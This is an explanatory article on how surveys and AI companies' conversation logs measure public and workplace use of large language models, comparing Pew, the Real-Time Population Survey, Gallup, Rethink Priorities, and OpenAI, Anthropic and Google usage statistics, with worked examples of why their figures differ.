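# Surveys of how people use large language models and how useful they find them

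## What Open Philanthropy asked for in 2023 and what a survey of AI use has to measure

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and can then answer questions and write prose and code. An LLM product is any tool built on such a model, including coding assistants, drafting features in office software, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, pollsters have asked the public about these products, economists have asked workers, and AI companies have counted and sorted the conversations on their own servers. Their figures differ a great deal, partly because their methods differ and partly because "use" can mean one try two years ago or several hours every day.

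### The request

In November 2023, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, issued two calls for research proposals. Ajeya Cotra, who oversaw its funding of research on risks from AI, announced them in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (2023). The first offered funding for benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) for LLM agents. These agents are systems that let a model act, for instance by browsing the web or running code. The second covered almost any other research on how LLM systems might affect the real world over the next few years. Cotra wrote most of the second call, with Isabel Juniewicz and Tom Davidson.

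Open Philanthropy issued both calls because experts disagreed about the likely effects of AI agents. Some expected agents to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, and others expected a modest effect on a few sectors. In the benchmark call, Open Philanthropy argued that the evidence was so thin that each side could interpret it to fit its own view, and that sensible policy on safety, security and regulation depended on accurate near-term forecasts. Better measurement would let governments match their requirements to the risk and would give everyone some warning. Unlike a benchmark, a survey can record what people get out of a model in ordinary life and work, though it cannot test what the model is capable of.

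The polling item in Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* covers whether and how heavily members of the public use LLM products, which tasks they use them for, and how useful they find them. The funder said it would especially like surveys with deeper interviews about which tasks the products help with and which they don't. It also wanted surveys of particular important uses, such as using LLM agents to automate software development or AI research. It had seen informal surveys from Business.com and Fishbowl, but so far no "rigorous polls with random sampling."

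Those two surveys satisfied no one because of their samples. *With Little Employer Oversight, ChatGPT Usage Rates Rise Among American Workers* (Brooks, 2023), written for Business.com, reported that 99% of American workers had heard of ChatGPT and 57% had tried it, based on an online poll of 1,996 people. Fishbowl's sample was much bigger, and *Using ChatGPT Correctly on the Job* (Navarra, 2023) reports that 43% of its 11,793 professionals used AI tools for work. But as HR Dive noted, the respondents were all users of Fishbowl, a social app for talking about one's career. Even a very large sample of them cannot represent workers who have never installed it.

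The complaint about random sampling was not quite right, because eight months earlier the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, had asked 10,701 adults about ChatGPT, recruiting them by drawing home addresses at random. Pew's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT, but few have tried* (2023) reported that 58% had heard of it and 14% had tried it. Of those who had tried it, 35% called it extremely or very useful, 39% somewhat useful, and 27% not very or not at all useful. Pew polled another 5,057 adults on chatbots that July. In the March sample, about one in ten employed adults who knew of ChatGPT had used it at work, compared with 27% of all workers in Brooks's Business.com figures, a large difference even after allowing for the different months. Still, Pew's March results sorted use only into entertainment, learning and work, and did not cover how much people used the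 tool, so there was still a gap to fill, though a smaller one than the funder described.

Another concern was that filling this gap might do harm. Good measurements can advertise commercial uses, draw in investment and help developers improve their systems faster. Cotra accepted that speeding up AI is harmful, other things equal, because the world is not ready for very powerful systems, but judged that the benefits of a shared scientific picture of what LLMs can do outweighed that harm. To check that this view was not eccentric, Cotra put the plan to 47 senior people who worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative. These replies are decent evidence that the decision was not just one person's mistake, but weaker evidence that it was correct. The concern applies much more to agent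 benchmarks, which developers can work to improve on, than to surveys asking the public whether a chatbot helped with a task such as writing an email.

### What the money bought

Open Philanthropy closed the impacts call on 3 May 2024 after making $2 million in grants, compared with $25 million for the benchmark call. About 6% of the $2 million went to polling. Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities — Research on LLM Use* records a grant of $115,887, awarded in April 2024, for surveys and interviews led by David Moss at Rethink Priorities, a think tank that runs its own polls. Open Philanthropy gave more to a project collecting examples of LLM use: $266,805 to Carnegie Mellon University (*Carnegie Mellon University LLM Use Case Database*) and $133,402 to UC Santa Barbara (*UC Santa Barbara LLM Use Case Database*).

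Rethink Priorities published three reports. The first, *LLM use in the workplace*, appeared in June 2025 and covered the deeper interviews. Between April and July 2024, the researchers interviewed 19 self-described power users, recruited mostly through technology forums and a data science group. Nearly all of them used LLMs for the same tasks as a novice would (searching, summarising, explaining, writing), but far more often. A few had built something more elaborate. One consultant had built an insurer a system that transcribed customer calls live, passed the text to GPT with the policy documents, and showed the service agent which clauses applied. Some interviewees said that half or more of their attempts produced nothing useful, but they didn't mind much because they could spot the failures quickly. Almost none had a systematic way of checking for errors.

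The second report, *Estimating the usage and utility of LLMs in the US general public*, surveyed 1,370 US adults online in November 2024 and estimated that 47% had used some LLM and 40% had used ChatGPT. Among users, 61% had used an LLM for search, 42% for explanations and 40% for writing. The 11% who reported automating tasks often described simpler requests. One had asked for a two-day travel guide, and another had told Siri to turn on the lights. More than half of the people who reported each kind of use rated LLMs very or extremely useful for it.

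The third report, *Adoption and uses of LLMs among U.S. tech workers*, published in July 2025, describes an early 2025 survey of 1,963 people with programming backgrounds. Of these, 91% had used an LLM for work, and 51% of those users had used one for coding. Their main complaint was accuracy, which 57% named as a barrier, compared with 23% of the general public. A quarter said they used an LLM agent, but the researchers suspected that some of them meant an ordinary chatbot. This is the closest the project came to addressing the funder's interest in agents that automate software development. None of the three reports is a survey of AI researchers.

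Both surveys also asked about productivity, using two versions of the question. Some respondents compared their current productivity with their productivity before they had LLMs, and others imagined how it would change if they lost access.

| Group | Output now, compared with before LLMs | Output without LLMs, compared with now |
|---|---|---|
| Public, using LLMs for work or study | 1.03 times | 0.93 times |
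| Tech workers | 1.22 times | 0.88 times |

If both versions measured the same thing, an answer of 0.93 would correspond to a past gain of about 1.08, and 0.88 to a gain of about 1.14. The public therefore put the loss higher than the gain, while the tech workers did the reverse. The public's figures, in the first row, are weak evidence because fewer than 180 people answered each version and the margin of error around 1.03 includes the possibility of no gain. Still, a figure that changes with the wording is a poor basis for precise claims about output.

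### Counting use

An adoption rate is the share of a stated group who say they use an LLM product over a stated period, and it depends heavily on the period. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up will always count as having "ever" used it. Of the adults in the Rethink Priorities sample, 47% had ever used an LLM and 44% reported some use in a typical week. But 15% put that use at under an hour, which could mean a question every month or so, and without them weekly use falls to about 29% for the same people in the same month. Daily use is lower still. According to TechSpot, Pew found in 2026 that 49% of US adults use chatbots, but only about one in four adults do so every day.

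Even a daily user may do very little of their work with an LLM. Half of the tech workers in the Rethink Priorities survey used LLMs for two hours a week or less. If all ten people in an office spend two hours of a forty-hour week with a chatbot, the adoption rate is 100%, but the chatbot is involved in 5% of the hours. The share of users who do a task can also differ from its task share, which is the fraction of all use that falls on that task. If nine people each send a chatbot one search question and the tenth person sends 91 messages about code, 90% of users search, but coding's task share is 91%. Surveys mostly report shares of users, while company records report shares of use, so the two can look contradictory when both are correct.

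Usefulness is different from use. People normally rate a tool only for the tasks they use it for, so the ratings leave out those who gave up on it. If 100 people try a tool for translation and the 60 who dislike it stop, a survey will collect ratings only from the 40 who are satisfied. Rethink Priorities makes this point about its own results. Usefulness is also more than time saved. Tech workers reported the largest weekly savings from automation, data analysis and coding, around three hours each, but gave their highest ratings to translation, writing and explanation.

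### Choosing and adjusting a sample

A probability sample is drawn at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as the postal service's file of home addresses, so the researcher knows each entry's chance of selection. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, often for a reward. In a 2021 test, Pew Research Center compared three samples of each kind with official statistics on 28 questions (*Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*). The probability samples were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8.

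Opt-in polls that ask "have you used X?" tend to overestimate use, because some respondents click "yes" to anything that might qualify them for a paid survey. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes an opt-in survey of 11,114 people in which 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had made up, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. If 6% of a sample says yes to everything, a poll will show about 19% adoption when the true figure is 14%, an error of more than a third. When the true figure is 50%, the poll will show 53%, a much smaller relative error. Early opt-in polls, taken when adoption was low, were therefore the most exposed to this problem. So far, the false answers seem to come mostly from people and old-fashioned scripts; the research covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating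 online survey data?* did not find chatbots filling in the forms.

Random selection has its own weakness, because people can decline the invitation. Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that a random draw no longer tells a reader much about accuracy. They work for a firm that sells both kinds of sample, but they get some support from Pew's own test, in which all three random panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points and the opt-in samples did better. Random samples still look more reliable for measuring whether people have used a chatbot. The Rethink Priorities survey, which used opt-in online panels, put ChatGPT use at 40% in November 2024. Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT, about double the share* put it six points lower three months later, when actual use had presumably risen.

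Researchers usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting the responses. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents have degrees, in a country where 40% of adults do, and half of the graduates and a fifth of the others use a chatbot. The unweighted estimate of chatbot use is 38%. Counting each graduate as two-thirds of a person and everyone else as one and a half lowers it to 32%. Weighting works only for traits that the researcher has measured and has population figures for. If keen users of new technology are more likely to join survey panels, they will still be overrepresented after weighting by age and education.

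An earlier Rethink Priorities sample had gone badly wrong by including too many Reddit users. For the 2024 survey, it balanced recruitment on social media use. It then modelled how LLM use varies with age, income and other traits, and applied the model to official population counts. As a check, it also ran ordinary weighting that included internet habits and Reddit use, and the estimated share of people who had ever used an LLM fell from 47% to 44%. The change of method probably caused the drop, because ordinary weighting without those extra traits produced a similar one. The check therefore doesn't remove any bias from unusually keen respondents.

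### Answers and logs

All the evidence so far relies on people's own reports of what they did. The alternative is to use the logs a company keeps of conversations with its product. For example, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted ChatGPT messages by topic. Logs don't depend on memory, but they cover only one company's customers and contain nothing about people who don't use the product.

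*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compared the logs of students given ChatGPT accounts with the students' own reports of what they had done. Being allowed to use AI raised the share of students using it by 66 percentage points in the logs and by 61 in the self-reports. Explaining concepts was the most common purpose in both. But 17% of students reported drafting with ChatGPT and 14% reported editing with it, both less than the logs showed. Students have an obvious motive to underreport those uses. Self-reports of time spent are probably less accurate than yes-or-no answers, judging by research on phones. A meta-analysis cited in *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* found that fewer than 10% of people's screen-time estimates came within 5% of what the device had logged.

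Rethink Priorities tried a rough version of the same comparison for the whole country. It estimated from October 2024 web traffic that about 15% of US adults visited ChatGPT's site in a month, and thought this compatible with 40% having ever tried ChatGPT. The 15% is harder to reconcile with the estimate that 29% used some LLM every week, although website traffic misses people who used an app or another company's product. The researchers also mention an outside forecast of 67.7 million monthly US ChatGPT users by the end of 2024, about 50% more than the 45.7 million they had estimated from the traffic before removing children.

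## Polls of the public and surveys of workers

### Pew's February 2026 poll

Pew polled 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The respondents belong to a standing panel. About once a year, Pew recruits new members by drawing home addresses at random from the postal service's delivery file, which covers 90% to 98% of the population, and posting each household a letter and a small reward. It selects the adult with the next birthday, so that the most willing member of the household can't just volunteer. Panel members get $5 to $15 per survey, and 189 respondents took this one by telephone.

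Few of the people Pew selects end up answering. About 12% respond to the recruitment survey, and 74% of those agree to join the panel. Of the people who had joined, 40% were still active in February 2026, and 87% of the members Pew sampled for this poll completed it. Multiplying these rates shows that about 31 of every 1,000 people originally selected took part. The poll's margin of error, 1.6 percentage points, reflects only random variation in who was selected and doesn't account for any differences between the people who took part and those who didn't.

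Weighting partly corrects for this. Pew adjusts for age, sex, education, race, religion, party, volunteering, voting in 2024 and how often people go online. The last of these probably matters most here, because people who are always online are likely to be keener on both web surveys and chatbots. But if chatbot users were still 1.2 times as likely as non-users with the same traits to get through all four stages, a true figure of 44.5% would show up as 49% even after weighting. That 4.5-point error would be somewhat unusual, since random panels missed official figures by an average of 2.6 points in Pew's 2021 test.

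The 49% of adults who use chatbots include 24% who do so at least once a day and 15% who do so less than several times a week. Some 42% of all adults use them to search for information, and 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. Among adults under 50, 57% use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Among people who don't use chatbots, 60% cited lack of interest as a major reason and 29% cited not knowing how, while 40% said they were not at all likely to use one in the next year.

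Pew's figure for chatbot use was 16 points lower eighteen months earlier, at 33% in August 2024, but the two surveys differed in their wording and in whom they asked. In 2024 Pew asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot, and only of people who had heard of chatbots. It counted the 28% who had heard nothing about them as non-users. In 2026 it asked everyone "Do you ever use" one. The new wording should lower the count by leaving out people who have stopped. Asking everyone should raise it if some people who say they have never heard of chatbots actually use them, and a test on another survey, described below, suggests that some do.

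Neither question covers the AI-written summaries that now appear above many search results. Six in ten adults told Pew that they read these, and another one in ten weren't sure. Counting these readers as users would put the total at 60% or more, depending on how many chatbot users skip the summaries. Reading an unrequested summary is a much weaker sign of adoption than opening a chatbot, and probably few people would call it using AI, though some apparently do. In Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?*, a June 2025 survey of 1,163 adults from another panel recruited mostly from randomly selected addresses, 57% said they used generative AI for some personal purpose, eight points more than Pew found eight months later. Of those users, 74% named internet searches or browsing.

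### The Real-Time Population Survey

The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) is cheaper. It uses an opt-in panel and relies on checks against official statistics. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming added questions on AI to it in 2024 for *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), and have repeated them every quarter since August of that year. Each wave has about 5,000 respondents aged 18 to 64, drawn from some 15 million people who have signed up with the survey company Qualtrics, which fills quotas for age, sex, education, income and other traits. According to the paper's appendix, the survey drops anyone who finishes in under half the typical time or won't promise to give their best answers. Qualtrics then removes about another 10% of responses that look suspicious.

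The RPS copies many questions word for word from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the US government's monthly survey of employment. The researchers can therefore weight their sample to match the CPS and also compare the two surveys on results for which they set no quotas. Earnings were similar in the two surveys even before weighting, as was the mix of industries (a correlation of 0.89). But in the 2024 waves, 8.0% of the RPS sample were unemployed, against 3.2% in the CPS. Among graduates, the most overrepresented degrees were in computing, mathematics and statistics, so the sample may contain too many people who like computers despite its similar mix of industries.

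Employed respondents are asked "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and whether they use it outside their job. Anyone who says yes to either counts as a user. The work question copies a 1984 CPS question about computers. The figures below come from two series by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) on the St. Louis Fed's data site: *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

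| Wave | Use for any purpose, adults 18–64 | Use for work, employed adults 18–64 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| November 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% |
| February 2025 | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| May 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% |
| August 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| November 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% |
| February 2026 | 57.9% | 43.4% |
| May 2026 (latest) | 61.8% | 45.2% |

The dip in work use in late 2024 is about the size that chance alone can produce with some 3,700 workers in each wave. The rise since then is much too large and steady to be due to chance.

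When Pew ran its poll in February 2026, the RPS figure for any use was nine points above Pew's 49%. Most of that gap comes from the surveys' different age ranges. People aged 65 and over make up just over a fifth of US adults, and only about a quarter of them use chatbots. Leaving them out raises Pew's figure to roughly 56%, two points below the RPS. The remaining difference could easily come from the RPS's broader term "generative AI", which includes image generators. The close match is reassuring about the opt-in panel, at least now that use is common and a few false "yes" answers make little difference.

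### What happens when the awareness question comes first

The RPS figure for late 2024 differs between versions of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick and colleagues. The working paper, revised in February 2025, reported that nearly 40% of adults under 65 used generative AI. The journal version reports 45% for the same two waves.

In August 2025, Bick and colleagues ran an experiment on the order of their survey questions. They had previously asked people whether they had heard of generative AI, and asked only those who said yes whether they used it. Now they randomly assigned respondents to that order or to a new one, which first asked everyone whether they used it and then asked non-users why not, with never having heard of it as one of the options. Under the old order, 79.6% were counted as having heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% under the new one. The share of users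 among those who had heard of it was similar in both groups, so the old order must have been missing users as well as non-users. The researchers suspect that some people deny having heard of something because they expect fewer questions that way.

They therefore reweighted the 2024 answers, which raised the estimates of use by 5 to 6 points. They justified applying a 2025 correction to 2024 by noting that the share who said they had heard of generative AI, under the old order, was almost the same in both years (79.4% and 79.6%). A Pew finding weakens that argument. The share of adults who had heard of chatbots rose from 72% in August 2024 to 87% in February 2026. If awareness was rising among RPS respondents too while the reported share barely changed, more of the "never heard of it" answers were true in 2024 than in 2025. The 45% would then be a little too high, and growth since 2024 a little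 faster than the table suggests.

The experiment also helps interpret Pew's trend. If Pew's awareness question caused it to miss users at the same rate, its 2024 figure of 33% should have been about 37%. But that figure included people who had tried a chatbot and stopped. Scaling it down by the ratio of typical-week users to ever-users in the Rethink Priorities survey (44 to 47) gives about 34%. This estimate is rough and relies on numbers from outside Pew, but it suggests that the effects of Pew's two changes nearly cancelled out and that most of the 16-point rise was real.

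### Use task by task

Since August 2025 Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, have also used the RPS to find out which parts of their jobs people use AI for. They use O*NET, the US government's catalogue of the activities that make up each occupation. It has about 2,000 detailed activities, far too many to put to anyone, so the survey narrows them down:

1. The worker types in a job title, and software matches it to an official occupation.
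2. The worker sees the ten activities that rank as most important for that occupation in O*NET, and ticks those that are part of their own job.
3. From those, the worker ticks the ones for which they regularly use generative AI.

A task's adoption rate is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it. Unlike a count based on chat logs, it includes people who never use AI.

The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), based on four survey waves covering nearly 14,000 workers, concludes that use is "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but only 40% of occupations have adoption rates above half, and 16% have rates above 70%. Rates for single tasks are much lower. More than 40% of tasks have rates above 20%, fewer than 3% have rates above 50%, and none reaches 70%. The highest rates are for reading documents to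 gather technical information and preparing research reports (both 61%). No one reported using AI to drive a truck or collect specimens from patients.

Among computer and information research scientists, 87% use AI, though no task in any occupation has a rate above 70%. An occupation's rate can be higher than the rate for any of its tasks because workers may use AI for different tasks. For example, if ten analysts all write reports, analyse data and read documents, and three use AI only for writing, three only for analysis and three only for reading, the occupation's rate is 90% and each task's rate is 30%.

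The type of work also predicts use less well than one might expect. Economists have scored occupations for "exposure" to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could plausibly affect. These scores account for between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations, depending on which set of scores is used. Medical secretaries and administrative assistants had a predicted rate of 61%, but only 17% of them use AI, perhaps because they handle private records. Even within one occupation, some people use AI for many tasks and others for none, and age, education and sex explain little of this difference. Workers with at least six months' experience of generative AI use it for more tasks. This fits the researchers' view that people learn on one task and move on to others, but it may also be that the people with the most to gain started first.

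The figures for small occupations may be unreliable. In the same data, 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI at work. These workers make up roughly one in a thousand of the US workforce, so the figure probably comes from a couple of dozen panel members at most, and a few careless answers would be enough to produce it.

### Why the surveys disagree

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares four estimates of AI use at work from the last two months of 2025. The estimates range from 18% to 78%.

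| Survey | Who answers | What the figure counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's business survey | Firms | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| RPS | Workers | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Workers whose employer uses LLMs | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Workers whose employer uses any AI | 78% |

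All four could be correct. If nine firms had five workers each and no AI, and a tenth had 155 workers, 80 of whom used AI, then 10% of firms would use AI, 40% of workers would use it, and 78% of workers would have an employer that uses it. Real US employment is nearly as concentrated, since firms with fewer than 50 employees are 95% of all firms but employ only 27% of workers. Allen thinks the estimates differ mostly because the surveys count different things, and recommends the RPS for the share of workers who use generative AI.

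Question wording also affects how many firms report using AI. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker whose accountant drafted letters with ChatGPT could reasonably answer no. The Bureau then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions". Reported use rose by 7.5 percentage points in manufacturing, to about two and a half times its previous level, and by 10.6 points in professional services, where it had already been much higher. Across all firms, the rate rose from a little under 10% in September to 18% at the end of the year. Most of that increase came from the new question, so figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

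Surveys that ask workers similar questions agree more closely in some respects. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 52% of US workers surveyed by the polling company Gallup used AI in their role in the second quarter of 2026, against 45% in the RPS. But Gallup counts anyone who uses AI at work at least a few times a year, and people who use it that rarely might well answer no to the RPS question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Daily use leaves less room for interpretation, and both surveys found a rate of 12% in late 2025. Pew's figure for use at work in February 2026, 38%, is lower than the RPS's 43% for that month, but Pew asked only about chatbots and included workers over 64.

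A third survey of workers is harder to reconcile with the others. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, polled about 25,100 people in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026. They found that use at work reached about 30% in early 2025, settled in the mid-to-high 30s and then declined late in the year. In the same months, the RPS recorded its largest quarterly rise in work use, and Gallup's total was flat. In November 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) still listed one falling series and two rising towards 50%.

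Hartley and colleagues ask whether people have heard of generative AI before asking whether they use it, an order that lowered reported use in the RPS experiment. This could explain why their estimate of use is low, but not why it fell, since they used the same order throughout. They suggest that interest in the tools had levelled off, and point to declining Google searches for "ChatGPT" and "Gemini". But people who already use a tool regularly have little reason to search for it. A change in who answered the survey seems a more likely explanation for the fall. The researchers drew their respondents at random from a commercial panel rather than from the workforce, and weighted by a few broad traits such as age, race and education. The RPS weights also include occupation, on which AI use depends heavily. Gallup's samples are far larger, with 23,717 employees in Gallup (2026)'s February survey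 alone. The rising series are therefore more believable, although Gallup's recent growth has been mainly in how often employees use AI. The share using it at all barely changed between late 2025 and mid-2026, while the share using it at least a few times a week rose from 26% to 30%.

Hartley and colleagues also ran comparable surveys abroad in 2025 and found that fewer than 25% of workers in Italy, Canada and Japan used generative AI at work, compared with about 40% or more in the UK, Ireland and Australia. Canada's economy is very similar to that of the US, so its low figure is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact ranking.

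### People who hide their use

Survey figures will also be too low if people are embarrassed to admit using AI. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, asked 338 university students about their own use and their peers' use. About 60% said they used AI, but the students put use among their peers at about 90%. Since the students are one another's peers, accurate answers should have given similar figures. The researchers then asked undergraduates to explain the gap. The undergraduates mostly cited shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work, according to the University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* (2026).

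The 30-point gap is probably an overestimate of how much students hide. KQED noted that students may also be wrong about their peers, since a few classmates who talk about ChatGPT all the time could make its use look universal. In the experiment that gave students ChatGPT accounts, the share who said they had used AI was only five points lower than the share whose logs showed it. But those students had permission, so they had less to be ashamed of.

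Surveys of workers could understate or overstate AI use. Allen notes that early surveys found many employees using AI without their managers' knowledge or approval, whereas senior executives may now feel pressure to say that their firm uses it. If admitting to AI use has become easier since 2024, some of the growth in these surveys comes from people who were already using it.

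## What companies' usage records show and where they disagree with surveys

Companies' usage records include use that people may be too embarrassed to report in a survey, such as a student's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published statistics from such records, which cover millions of conversations, while a survey has a few thousand answers. But conversations aren't labeled with the user's job or purpose, so the company has to infer both from the text, usually with one of its own models. Much of the disagreement with surveys comes from this inference.

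### How a conversation becomes a statistic

Google's process is fairly typical. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, took 14.65 million interactions with Google's AI products from two weeks in April 2026 and handled them like this:

1. Software strips out contact details, financial records, health information and other personal data.
2. A classifier decides whether each interaction is for work.
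3. A Gemini model summarises the interaction, and the system discards the full text.
4. The system groups similar summaries into clusters and drops any cluster with fewer than ten users.
5. A model matches each cluster to an official category. For work, these are occupations and O*NET tasks. For everything else, they are the activities in the US government's time-use survey.

Nobody asks the users what they were doing, so the companies can't directly check whether their labels are correct. Google had a model write artificial interactions for known categories and counted how often its labeling process identified the right category. A conversation written to fit a category is probably easier to label than a real one. Google also compared its labels with human ratings, as OpenAI did for its own classifier. For OpenAI's comparison, Chatterji and colleagues used 149 conversations from WildChat,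 a public collection of chatbot logs, and found that the human raters often disagreed with one another. Results for broad categories are therefore more reliable than results for narrow ones.

### ChatGPT

In a 2025 OpenAI study, Chatterji and colleagues, including Deming of the RPS, analyzed about 1.1 million messages from consumer ChatGPT accounts. They used GPT-5 to classify each message, with the ten messages before it as context. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. The number of work messages still grew 3.4-fold over the year, but the number of other messages grew eightfold. Most of the growth in non-work messages came from existing users.

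Practical guidance and writing each made up about 28% of ChatGPT messages, and seeking information made up 21%. More than half of the writing requests were to edit, critique or translate text that the user supplied. Programming accounted for only 4.2% of all messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%.

OpenAI now updates these statistics regularly under the name Signals, and anyone can download them from *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). The October 2026 update, *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026), extends the series to September 2026. The non-work share seems to have stopped rising, since *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) cites a 2026 OpenAI figure of 69%. Requests involving images and other media were the fastest-growing use in the second quarter of 2026, at 7.8% of messages, according to *From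 asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026). People were more than twice as likely to ask ChatGPT to produce something at work as outside it.

Signals excludes enterprise accounts, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, people who give their age as under 18, and people who have opted out of having their chats used for training (OpenAI, 2026). Technical help fell from nearly 12% of ChatGPT messages to 5% in the year to mid-2025, and OpenAI thinks Codex is now drawing technical work away from the chatbot. Because Signals leaves out Codex, the share of coding in its records could fall even if people were writing much more code with AI.

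### Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index series began with *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025). They matched one million conversations from free and individual paid accounts to O*NET's nearly 20,000 task descriptions. Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up 37% of the total. In about 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, and in about 4% they used it for at least three-quarters.

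Those last figures use a low threshold. A task counted if it appeared in 15 conversations from five accounts, even if none of the users worked in the relevant occupation. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that a person's request for diet advice may be counted as dietitians' work.

Anthropic later added business use through its API, which lets other companies' software call its models. In January 2026, it also began asking Claude set questions about each transcript, such as how complex the task was, whether it was for work and whether Claude had succeeded (Anthropic, 2026). Because Claude judges success from the transcript, its ratings don't measure whether users found the answers useful once they tried them.

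In its newest report, Anthropic concludes that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. A year earlier, most Claude use was conversation. Now many people give a long task to Claude Code, a coding agent, or Cowork, a similar product for other work, and leave it to run. For blog posts and articles, the median chat or Cowork conversation has 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session has a single human prompt. A study that counts messages, as OpenAI's does, would give a post from that Claude Code session a thirteenth of the weight of one from the chat or Cowork conversation.

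Counting conversations also hides how much they differ in size. Work conversations about building an app use more than three times as many tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median. An app-building conversation therefore uses about fifteen times as many tokens as an explanation, but each counts as one conversation. Anthropic now labels what each conversation produced. Explanations are the most common output of chat and Cowork conversations, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%.

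Anthropic also now samples conversations every day. Earlier reports used a single week, which for the March 2026 report was 5 to 12 February, according to PPC Land. One week can be unrepresentative of the rest of the year. For example, tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

### Gemini, and what all three leave out

Google's records show a much larger share of personal use. Iscenko and colleagues classified only 14% of conversational use as work, probably in part because their sample includes AI Mode, a chatbot version of Google's search engine. Work use appeared in occupations that account for 88% of US employment. In the median occupation with any use, 21% of tasks appeared in the data.

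Axios' *Google* (2026) reported this last figure as the average worker using AI for 21% of tasks, which is a different claim. If an occupation has ten tasks, and half its workers use AI for one task while the other half use it for a different one, then 20% of the tasks appear in the logs, but each worker uses AI for only 10% of them. The logs can still include 20% of the tasks if most of the workers never use AI.

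| Records | Latest data | Use outside work | Notable omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Signals | Messages up to September 2026 | 69% of messages | Enterprise accounts, Codex |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Daily samples, spring 2026 | Personal use about 35% on weekdays, just under 50% at weekends (coursework is separate) | Claude Code in many results; API use that doesn't go directly through Anthropic |
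| Google ATLAS | Interactions, April 2026 | 86% of conversational use | Paid API use, office software, search summaries, coding agents |

None of the three covers rival products or people who don't use AI. The companies also decide what to release. OpenAI and Anthropic publish shares for individual tasks but Google does not, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison described below with Google's data. Google's economists say they found no evidence in ATLAS that AI is about to displace white-collar workers on a massive scale, but their sample excludes paid API use and coding agents, where one would look first for it.

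### Testing the logs against a survey

Bick and colleagues compared task shares in chat records with their own survey, in which workers tick the parts of their job they use AI for. They first worked out what a chat share measures. A task's share of all chats is proportional to the product of three quantities:

share of chats ∝ share of work × adoption rate × chats per use

Take two tasks that differ in all three.

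| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all work | 40% | 10% |
| Adoption rate | 20% | 40% |
| Chats per use | 1 | 5 |
| Work done with AI (share of work × adoption) | 8% | 4% |
| Relative number of chats | 8 | 20 |
| Share of the two tasks' AI-assisted work | 67% | 33% |
| Share of the two tasks' chats | 29% | 71% |

Task B accounts for 71% of the chats but only a third of AI-assisted work. Someone with only the logs could not tell whether its share of chats is high because the task is common, because it is popular with AI users, or because it takes many chats to get right.

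The survey measures both the amount of each kind of work and the rate of AI adoption for it, so Bick and colleagues could calculate each task's share of AI-assisted work and compare it with the chat records. Across 332 categories of work activity, the correlation was 0.11 with OpenAI's data, 0.34 with Anthropic's and 0.10 with Microsoft's records of its Copilot chatbot, where 1 would be a perfect match. The companies' records also matched one another poorly, with correlations of 0.38 between OpenAI and Anthropic and 0.08 between Anthropic and Microsoft.

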